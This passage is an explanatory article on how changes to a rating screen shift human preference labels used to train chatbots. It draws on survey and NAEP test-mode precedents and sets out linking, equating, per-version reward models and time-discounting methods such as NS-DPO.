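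The new method barely changed the overall unemployment rate, but it raised the measured rate for men aged 65 and over by 69 per cent and changed the recorded reasons for unemployment. People returning to the job market had made up 24.6 per cent of the unemployed in 1993, and the new method added about 7.8 points to that share. The old questionnaire asked whether people had started looking for work because they "lost or quit a job". The new one asked what they had been doing before they started looking, which gave them more reason to mention time spent outside the labour market. Minor changes in definitions probably contributed too.

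### From paper to tablets in US schools

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of pupils across the United States, moved its mathematics and reading tests for grades 4 and 8 from paper to tablets in 2017. In most schools, the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) randomly assigned some pupils to paper and the rest to tablets. Schools with fewer than 21 pupils used only one format. No pupil took the test both ways, so memory could not affect the comparison. In each subject and grade, about 40,000 pupils used paper and 150,000 used tablets, according to a letter from NCES (2018) to Louisiana's education chief.

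On average, pupils answered a larger share of questions correctly on paper than on tablets. In grade 4, the gap was 3.7 percentage points in mathematics and 5.3 points in reading. In grade 8, it was 2.9 points in mathematics and 1.9 points in reading.

NCES then linked the tablet scores to earlier years in two steps, described on NAEP's page about the reading test. Most of the 2017 paper questions had also appeared in 2015, so NCES first used them as bridge items to link the paper scores from the two years. It then compared the 2017 paper and tablet groups. Both were drawn at random from the same population of pupils, so NCES could treat any overall difference between them as an effect of the format and adjust the tablet scores to remove it.

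An adjustment that is right for the country can be wrong for a single state, for instance one whose pupils rarely use tablets. NCES compared adjusted tablet scores with paper scores in 52 states and other jurisdictions, for two subjects and two grades. Of the 208 differences, 21 were statistically significant, and two remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. NCES considered the variation largely consistent with sampling error. However, tests at the 5 per cent level would give about ten significant results by chance, so 21 suggests that a few states had small differences. Such differences are hard to confirm with only about 500 paper pupils per state, subject and grade. For example, Louisiana's fourth-graders scored three points lower in reading on tablets than on paper even after the adjustment, but the difference was not significant.

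A later preprint, *Digital Assessment Mode Effects in K-12*, examined NAEP data from about 930,000 pupils and 1,385 questions. Scores were generally lower on digital tests. The drop was similar across the questions within a test and differed little between groups of pupils, so a single adjustment per test is reasonable in this case. Pupils' reports of difficulty and effort did not consistently match the differences in their scores, which is a reason not to rely on asking raters whether a new screen feels harder.

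Both precedents concern facts or test answers rather than opinions about chatbots, so their effect sizes do not apply to chatbot ratings. Their study designs do apply, though the unemployment survey shows the risk of using the weaker one. A chatbot company can usually randomise more easily than a statistical agency because its software already controls what each rater sees.

### What feedback tools record

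In principle, existing software could store all the fields in the sample record. *Trinity-RFT* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Alibaba for training language models by reinforcement learning. The system can keep training data in a permanent database, with separate formats for a model's attempts at a task and for preference pairs. It uses version control when the data change, for example when a delayed reward arrives for an earlier attempt. It also tracks *lineage*, meaning where data came from and how they were processed. For human ratings it uses Label Studio, an annotation tool in which developers can build rating screens from tagged text.

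This kind of version control tracks the data, so it can show that someone changed or reused a preference pair, but not what question the rater saw. Because Pan and colleagues made Trinity-RFT's data formats customisable, a team that uses it could add a field for the interface version and calculate the fingerprint from the text that defines the Label Studio screen.

The usual notation for preference data makes the interface easy to overlook. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), a survey of how developers build such data, represents each training example as $(x, y, s)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a set of candidate answers, and $s$ is the preference signal an evaluator assigns to them. The interface has no symbol of its own, so it has to be treated as part of the evaluator. If developers added the interface version $v$ and wrote $(x, y, s, v)$, a dataset without a column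 for it would look incomplete.

### What outsiders can check

D'Alonzo and colleagues treat RLHF as survey research, but they also compare it to content moderation because it determines which outputs a model may produce. They focus on how companies select and instruct raters. In their view, companies tell raters in advance what counts as good behaviour and then filter out or merge their disagreements, so the data represent a much narrower view than "human preferences" suggests. Treating RLHF as a survey, they also criticise how companies define the population that raters are supposed to represent, and how companies aggregate and interpret the answers.

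To see how these practices have changed, they read OpenAI's technical reports, system cards (documents about a model's abilities and risks) and product documentation from 2017 onwards. They also built an interactive chart showing how the company's stated reasons for its design choices developed. They conclude that companies disclose too little for anyone to evaluate properly how well the models serve people with different values. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) also used public documents to audit six model families from five organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

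Documents of this kind can show when a company changed its stated aims, but not whether raters' labels shifted as a result. To find that out, an outsider would need to know which interfaces and instructions the company used, when it used them, and how many labels came from each. Anyone can take a screenshot of the thumbs buttons in a public chatbot, but paid annotators usually work on screens the public never sees. Some instructions are public, such as those OpenAI released for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. But Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that the default terms of data vendors' contracts often forbid buyers from releasing the data they buy.

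There are good reasons to keep some of this private. Rater identifiers, exact times and device details could together reveal who the raters are, and Netflix altered some dates in its published data to protect its customers. Bridge items lose their value if raters can find them online with suggested answers. Detailed instructions on what a model should refuse could help people get around the refusals. A company that has paid millions of dollars for labels also does not want to give them to competitors.

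None of these reasons applies to a simple log of interface changes. For each change, the log would give the date, what was altered, how many labels the company collected before and after, and how far the average label moved in a randomised comparison. Such a log would have settled most of the questions about the Netflix jump without revealing any customer's ratings. A company could let an independent auditor inspect anything more sensitive.

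Even a fairly open organisation will be asked to release more data. NCES answered Louisiana's questions with state and national figures and promised to publish a technical paper covering the other states. *The 2017 NAEP Results* (2018) still called for a full public release of the data, because the switch to tablets had complicated the usual comparisons between states and years. With that data, outside researchers could test the adjustment themselves instead of relying on the agency's checks.

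### Freezing an interface or improving it

Never changing the interface is the simplest way to keep labels comparable, but it also preserves the interface's faults. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* comparison, new labels improved the reward model far more when annotators had guidelines and a search engine. A company that had kept its basic interface would have missed that added improvement.

A question's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. The old unemployment questionnaire used "layoff" for a temporary loss of work from which people expected to be called back, but by the late 1980s most people used the word for a permanent one. The form also had no category for people who worked part time because of problems with child care. Interviewers opened with "keeping house or something else?" when the person "appears to be a homemaker", which by then could both offend and confuse.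 The meaning of a star labelled "notably helpful" could also change as users come to expect more from chatbots.

Measuring a change costs money, and a lack of funding can keep a poor instrument in use. Statisticians tested several recommended improvements to the unemployment survey in the 1980s, but Polivka and Miller report that the old questions stayed because there was no funding for the large overlapping sample needed to measure the effect of the changes.

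A company can reduce this cost by saving up small improvements and introducing them together. Having fewer versions also limits the error that builds up when analysts link each version to the one before. If every link has an independent standard error of 0.03 stars, a chain of nine links has a standard error of 0.09 stars, almost as large as the Netflix jump. But a comparison then measures only the combined effect of the improvements. The 1994 redesign changed the wording, the definitions and the technology at once, and Polivka and Miller could often only suggest which change had moved a particular figure.

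Another option is to leave a small random share of raters, perhaps 5 per cent, on the old screen indefinitely. The company can then compare each new version directly with the original, so errors do not accumulate from one version to the next. However, the company has to maintain outdated software, and the old screen may eventually no longer suit the material. A screen for comparing two short replies would be little use for judging an hour of work by an AI agent.

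Sometimes it is better to accept a break in comparability. Jack Buckley, a former head of NCES, told Education Week (2018) that digital tools changed pupils' performance on NAEP's writing test so much that the agency started a new trend line for it. He considered comparability a real concern, but said that "at some point paper and pencil become archaic".

The value of keeping new labels comparable with old ones depends on what the labels are for. NCES has a legal duty to report trends, so a break in the series is a serious loss. A film recommender also has reason to protect old ratings, since a rating from ten years ago may be the only record of what a customer thought of a film. Language-model developers have less to lose, because many of their older labels become less useful with each new model. It will often make sense for them to improve the screen and collect new labels, as long as they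 keep enough overlap between the old and new screens to know what changed.

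## Adjusting labels gathered under different interfaces

A company that has collected ratings of the same material on its old and new interfaces can work out how labels from one correspond to labels from the other. It can then convert the labels before training, or keep the original labels and have the model estimate the effect of each interface. Both approaches assume that the redesign changed how people use the scale but not which items they prefer.

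### Converting labels from one scale to another

*Linking* converts labels from one interface version to the scale of another. The methods come from educational testing, where different versions of an exam can differ in difficulty. Albano (2016), in *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to software for this purpose, gives a formula that matches both the averages and the spreads of two scales:

$$y = \mu_{\text{old}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{old}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,(x-\mu_{\text{new}}).$$

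Here $x$ is a label from the new interface, $y$ is its equivalent on the old scale, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the labels on each scale. Suppose that bridge items average 3.40 stars with a standard deviation of 1.10 on the old screen, and 3.60 with a standard deviation of 1.00 on the new one. A four on the new screen is then 0.40 standard deviations above average, which is equivalent to $3.40 + 1.10 \times 0.40 = 3.84$ stars on the old scale.

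Matching only the averages would give 3.80. The difference is larger at the ends of the scale, where the formula converts a new one-star rating to 0.54, below the lowest label on the old screen. A company will usually convert old labels to the new scale, because its future labels will come from the new screen. Inverting the formula converts an old four to 4.15.

Albano lists symmetry among the requirements for a proper conversion, so converting a rating to the other scale and back should return the starting value. A regression that predicts the old rating from the new one fails this requirement because it pulls every prediction towards the average. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.7, for example, the regression turns a new four into 3.71, and predicting the new rating from 3.71 gives 3.80. The conversion should also be the same for every population. If experienced annotators and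 newcomers react differently to the new screen, one formula will be wrong for at least one of the two groups.

#### When the difference varies along the scale

The formula assumes that a straight line relates the two scales. But suppose a redesign changes only the description of one star, from "poor" to "harmful", and most of the answers that used to get one star now get two. Ratings of three, four and five stars haven't changed, but the formula adjusts them too, because the average and spread of all the ratings have changed.

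*Equipercentile linking* avoids this by matching labels that have the same share of ratings below them. If $F(x)$ is the share of new ratings up to $x$, and $G(y)$ is the share of old ratings up to $y$, the conversion is

$$y = G^{-1}[F(x)].$$

The table compares the two methods on invented data for the same bridge items.

| Label | Share, old screen | Share, new screen | New label on the old scale (equipercentile) | New label on the old scale (average and spread) |
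| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 2% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 10% | 28% | 1.30 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 3.00 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 30% | 30% | 4.00 | 3.96 |
| 5 | 20% | 20% | 5.00 | 5.18 |

To convert a two-star rating from the new screen to the old scale, the analyst first finds its percentile. On the new screen, 2 per cent of ratings are below two stars and 28 per cent are at two stars. Adding the 2 per cent to half of the 28 per cent puts the rating at the 16th percentile. On the old screen, one-star ratings make up the lowest 20 per cent. If they are spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 stars, the 16th percentile is at 1.3 stars, which is the converted rating.

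Equipercentile linking needs more data because it estimates a separate point for each label. A five-star scale keeps this manageable, but with a slider from 0 to 100, the analyst would normally smooth the distributions first. Neither method can restore detail that the new screen didn't record. If raters now give five stars to both good and excellent answers, every five gets the same converted value.

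#### Without bridge items

If no items have labels from both screens, the analyst needs another measure that covers both batches. Suppose answers rated on the old screen average 3.40 stars and newer answers rated on the new screen average 3.80. A fact-checker scores both batches for accuracy, and the newer answers average one point higher. On the old screen, each additional point of accuracy was associated with 0.25 more stars. The newer answers would therefore have averaged about 3.65 stars on that screen, so the analyst would attribute the remaining 0.15 stars to the interface.

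The Tucker method works this way. It can underestimate real improvement, because errors in the fact-checker's scores weaken their apparent relationship with the ratings, and the method then attributes part of the improvement to the interface. Kolen and Brennan's *Linear Equating Models for the Common-item Nonequivalent-Populations Design* shows that the Levine method, an alternative from exam research, gives more weight to differences between groups. Both methods depend on assumptions that the analyst can't check without bridge items.

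### Estimating the interface effect during training

Instead of converting labels first, a company can extend the threshold model so that each interface version has its own cutpoints and noise:

$$P(y \le k \mid x, v) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\tau_{k,v}-r(x)}{s_v}\right).$$

The score $r(x)$ belongs to the answer and is the same on every screen. The cutpoint $\tau_{k,v}$ is the top of label $k$ on version $v$, and $s_v$ is the amount of noise on that version. An offset is the special case in which all the cutpoints move by the same amount. For pairwise choices, the corresponding formula is

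$$P(\text{left} \succ \text{right} \mid v) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{left}}-r_{\text{right}}}{s_v}+b_v\right),$$

where $b_v$ is the pull of the left-hand side of the screen. Training estimates the scores and the version parameters together, and the developer then uses only the scores.

In the earlier example of two screens with different amounts of noise, pooling the labels increased a one-point gap between two answers to 1.42. With a separate noise parameter for each screen, a gap of 1 fits both sets of labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that one noise parameter per annotator, fixed across all contexts, is a limited description of how people differ. One parameter per screen is limited in the same way, since a small display may make long answers harder to judge without affecting short ones.

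#### What has to overlap

The data must connect the interface versions, or many different sets of parameters will fit equally well. If no answer appears on both the old and new screens, the analyst could add half a point to the scores of all the new answers and to all the new cutpoints without changing any predicted probability.

To prevent this, she first fixes one version as the reference, for example by setting its noise to 1. She then needs answers that were rated under both versions. In principle, one answer with many ratings under each version is enough to estimate an offset. Estimating the noise as well takes at least two answers of different quality. Estimating every cutpoint takes answers from the whole quality range, because she can't locate the cutpoint between four and five stars using answers that never get more than three.

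Some raters also have to use both screens, unless the company assigned raters to screens at random. If generous people all used the new screen and strict people all used the old one, the model cannot separate the raters' generosity from a more lenient scale. In pairwise data, the same problem affects estimates of noise. If the old screen handled only coding and the new one only cooking, the better recipe might win more often than the better code did because raters on the new screen were more careful, or because the recipes differed more in quality.

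Training a separate reward model for each version still requires overlap, because each model's scores have their own arbitrary zero and, in effect, their own unit. Test developers have the same problem when they estimate the difficulty of questions in separate runs, and the teaching module *Linking and Equating II IRT Methods* covers procedures for putting the results on a common scale.

#### Giving the reward model a version marker

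A developer can also add the interface version to the reward model's input, for instance as a line of text before each prompt, so that the model can learn how ratings differ between versions. New answers that the model scores later have no interface version, so the developer enters the same one for all of them. Any offset tied to that version then shifts every score equally and doesn't affect comparisons between answers.

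In the bulleted-list example, the reward model attributed 42 per cent of the offset to lists. With a marker for the interface version, the best fit assigns the whole offset to the marker and none to lists. But this works only because both screens had some answers with lists and some without. If the new model's answers were all labelled on the new screen, their style already identifies the interface version, so the reward model can divide the offset between style and marker in any proportion.

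In pairwise training, the model has to combine the marker with the content of the answers, because anything the marker adds equally to both scores cancels. The model might then learn that raters on the new screen care more about accuracy. With the marker set to the new version, the model predicts how those raters would judge each answer, though the prediction is an extrapolation for subjects they have never rated.

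### Koren's time-aware recommender

Koren's contest model adjusts for changes over time without any information about the interface. For user $u$ on day $t$, it replaces a fixed level of generosity with

$$b_u(t) = b_u + \alpha_u\,\operatorname{dev}_u(t) + b_{u,t}.$$

The first term is the user's usual generosity. The second is a gradual drift, based on how far the day is from the average date of the user's ratings. The third adjusts for one particular day. Each film also has a fixed level plus an adjustment for each of 30 periods of about ten weeks. Finally, the factor $c_u(t)$ multiplies the film's level, so a user's ratings can respond more or less strongly to the film's general quality.

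Koren first tested these parts without any information about individual taste. He measured root mean squared error, the typical size of a prediction's error in stars, with extra weight on large errors.

| Changes over time in the model | Error |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.9799 |
| Films | 0.9771 |
| Films, gradual drift in users | 0.9731 |
| Films, gradual drift and single-day changes in users | 0.9605 |
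| All of these and $c_u(t)$ | 0.9555 |

The single-day adjustments brought the largest improvement. Koren suggests that they capture a user's mood, the influence of same-day ratings on one another, or a different member of the household using the account. The gains therefore come from all kinds of change over time and do not show how much correcting for the 2004 jump alone would improve predictions. The model has no term for a change across the whole site, so it spreads that jump over many separate film and user adjustments. A company that knows when its rating screen changed could add one parameter for each version.

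Koren also adapted a *neighbourhood model*, which predicts a rating from the same user's ratings of related films. In his version, a rating has less influence the further its date is from that of the predicted rating, and the model learns how fast this influence fades for each user. Together with the changing user and film levels, this reduced the error from 0.9002 to 0.8885. The reduction is only 1.3 per cent, but Koren considered the result significantly better than those of earlier neighbourhood methods.

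He also tried giving old ratings less weight in training, but predictions became more accurate as he weakened this discount and were best without it. Many old preferences persisted, and old ratings helped reveal relationships between films. If many people gave two films similar ratings in the same week of 2001, that is still evidence in 2005 that the films are related, even if those people's tastes have since changed.

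### Discounting old preferences in language models

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, had more success with discounting, in tests on language models with simulated changes in preference. Their method builds on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO treats an answer's score as the change in its probability since training began:

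$$r(x,a) = \tau \log\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)} + \text{a constant for the prompt}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $a$ is the answer, $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\tau$ is a scaling constant. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the language model to fit the recorded choices.

The new method, *non-stationary direct preference optimisation* (NS-DPO), lets the scores behind people's choices depend on time:

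$$P(a \succ a' \mid x,t) = \sigma\big(r(x,a,t)-r(x,a',t)\big).$$

The goal is to learn the preferences of the current period, $T$, without modelling how they changed. The method multiplies the loss on a pair from period $t$ by $\gamma^{T-t-1}$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. Son and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.95$ in several tests. At that value, a pair from the latest training period has full weight, one from 14 periods earlier has about half, and one from 50 periods earlier has 8 per cent. Son and colleagues also prove a limit on the resulting error for a simplified class of models, assuming the total drift stays within a known bound and every period supplies some data.

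All the tests used invented timelines. One gradually replaced survey answers from the United States with answers from Germany, Japan or Brazil over 100 periods. NS-DPO then predicted the later country's preferences with more than 60 per cent accuracy, compared with about 55 per cent for ordinary DPO. Another test labelled pairs of chatbot answers with one reward model before a set date and a different one afterwards. When nearly all the labels reversed and the date was recent, NS-DPO was up to 20 percentage points more accurate than ordinary DPO. It did about as well as ordinary DPO when 70 per cent or fewer reversed, and matched it on data with no change.

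Replacing one labelling model with another could represent a change in measurement as easily as a change in preferences, because in both cases the answers stay the same and the labels change on a particular date. Discounting the first model's labels worked because they conflicted heavily with the second model's, which the test treated as correct. A new rating screen would probably reverse far fewer than 70 per cent of the labels, so this experiment gives little reason to expect discounting to help there.

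Son and colleagues also tried adding the period to the prompt, which is similar to adding a version marker, but it made no meaningful difference. This is only weak evidence against version markers, because their training data had 100 periods and the test used a later one, whereas a company may have only two or three interface versions, all of which appear in its training data.

#### Later methods

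Researchers are still studying how to train models on changing preferences, and they differ on what to do with old data. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists the problem as a direction for future research and warns that models may forget what they learned earlier. *LifeAlign* (2025) trains on new preferences while protecting behaviour already learned. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning, summarises such methods in one objective, which rewards fitting current preferences and penalises moving away from earlier models or preferences. That objective has no term for how people entered their labels, so a shift in labels caused by an interface redesign would look like a change in preferences.

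*PREFER* (2026), a system that summarises product reviews for individual users, updates its estimate of what a user cares about after each interaction. When a simulated user's interest moved from one aspect of a product to another, the system's estimate also shifted, but with a delay.

Evidence from real people is rarer. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) collected participants' judgements over several sessions and trained a model on each person's responses. For one group of participants, the models became less accurate over time in three of four settings. Old labels can therefore become less useful even when the interface stays the same, but this result does not show whether discounting them would help.

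#### Why discounting is a poor fit for a redesign

When preferences drift, old labels describe opinions that people no longer hold, so it makes sense to rely on them less. After a change in how opinions are measured, old labels may still describe current opinions, but on a different scale. Converting them to the new scale could make them useful again, whereas discounting them removes most of their influence.

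Discounting also weights labels by their age instead of the screen they came from. Suppose a company collects the same number of labels in each of 100 periods and uses $\gamma = 0.95$. If the redesign came five periods ago, labels from the old screen still have 77 per cent of the weight, so most of the interface effect remains. If it came 45 periods ago, old labels are 55 per cent of the data but have only 9 per cent of the weight. In both cases, the discount makes the dataset about as informative as 39 equally weighted periods.

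### Simpler choices

**Comparing only within a version.** A company that turns ratings into pairs can require both ratings in a pair to come from the same version of the screen, so that an offset between versions cancels. This leaves fewer pairs. If a prompt has three answers rated on each of two versions, only six of the 15 possible pairs are within one version. Data that raters entered as pairwise choices already meets this condition. The restriction doesn't correct for changes in noise or in what raters notice, and it removes direct comparisons between the old and new models' answers if the screen changed when the model did.

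**Normalising by period.** An analyst can subtract each period's average rating and, if the spread also changed, divide by the standard deviation. This applies the linking formula to all of a period's items instead of only the bridge items. It works if the answers in both periods are equally good, but it erases any real improvement between models.

Suppose a new chatbot's answers are on average 0.3 stars better than the old one's, and a new screen adds 0.2 stars to every rating. The average rating rises from 3.4 to 3.9. The table compares two equally good answers, one from each model.

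| | Old model's answer | New model's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality on the old scale | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Recorded rating | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Average rating in that period | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| Rating after subtracting the average | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Rating after linking with bridge items | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The recorded ratings favour the newer answer by 0.2 stars, the size of the interface effect. The normalised ratings favour the older one by 0.3 stars, the size of the real improvement. In this example, normalising therefore introduces a larger error than leaving the ratings alone. Training a reward model on the normalised ratings would also not reward it for recognising what made the new chatbot better on average.

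A company with 50,000 old answers can have people rate 2,000 of them on the new screen and use those as bridge items to convert the remaining labels, rather than paying to relabel everything. If the original labels are two years old, the difference between the old and new labels includes both preference drift and the interface effect. The conversion is still acceptable if it is only used to predict current labels, but the company should not report the whole difference as the effect of the redesign. Relabelling the same items at regular intervals would help catch later changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for annotators whose labels change over time.

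**Discarding old labels** removes the old interface's effect completely but makes estimates noisier. Suppose that individual ratings have a standard deviation of one star, the uncorrected interface effect is 0.12 stars, and a type of answer has four old ratings for every new one. With 20 new ratings, the typical error in its average is 0.22 stars if the company uses only those, and 0.14 if it pools them with the 80 old ones. With 500 new ratings, the error is 0.04 stars without the old ratings and 0.10 with them. The two errors are about equal at 87 new ratings. The fewer new labels a company has, the more useful it is to convert the old ones instead of discarding them.

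The company should store whichever conversion rule it chooses alongside the reward model. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) treats thresholds and normalisation schemes as part of the reward function, and recommends documenting and versioning them with the model. Otherwise, another team may convert labels that have already been converted.

### When the order has changed

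Rescaling that gives higher values to higher labels preserves their order, so it cannot correct for an interface change that altered which items raters prefer. In the earlier example, raters preferred answer A to answer B when they gave most weight to accuracy, but preferred B when they gave more weight to thoroughness. Rescaling the first set of labels this way would still rank A above B.

Bridge items can reveal this problem. The analyst asks two separate groups of raters to judge the items on the old screen, and two more groups to judge them on the new one. She calculates each item's average rating in each group. The correlation between the two old-screen groups, $R_{\text{old}}$, shows how well the old screen agrees with itself, and $R_{\text{new}}$ does the same for the new screen. She then compares the correlation between the screens, $C$, with what the noise would allow:

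$$\rho = \frac{C}{\sqrt{R_{\text{old}}R_{\text{new}}}}.$$

If the redesign only relabelled the scale, $\rho$ should be close to 1. If $R_{\text{old}}$ is 0.80 and $R_{\text{new}}$ is 0.85, the denominator is 0.82. A correlation of 0.81 between the screens then gives $\rho = 0.98$, which is consistent with relabelling. A correlation of 0.60 gives 0.73, and with 500 bridge items the standard error would be roughly 0.04, so noise would be unlikely to explain the shortfall from 1. A curved relationship between the scales can also lower the correlation, so the analyst should first convert the averages by equipercentile linking.

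She should repeat the test after subtracting each prompt's average rating from the ratings of its answers. Otherwise, large differences between easy and hard prompts can produce a high correlation even if the new screen reverses many close choices. Those close choices matter to a reward model, which has to rank answers to the same prompt.

If $\rho$ is low, the remaining differences may show what changed. For example, long answers might be rated 0.3 stars lower on the new screen than the conversion predicts, and short answers 0.3 stars higher. Converting long and short answers separately could then recover some of the old labels, if the order within each group is stable. If the differences follow no clear pattern, the company can relabel the affected material. It can also train a reward model with two outputs, one for each screen, and score answers using only the output for the new screen.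 The old labels still help the model learn to represent answers, but they no longer directly determine its rankings.
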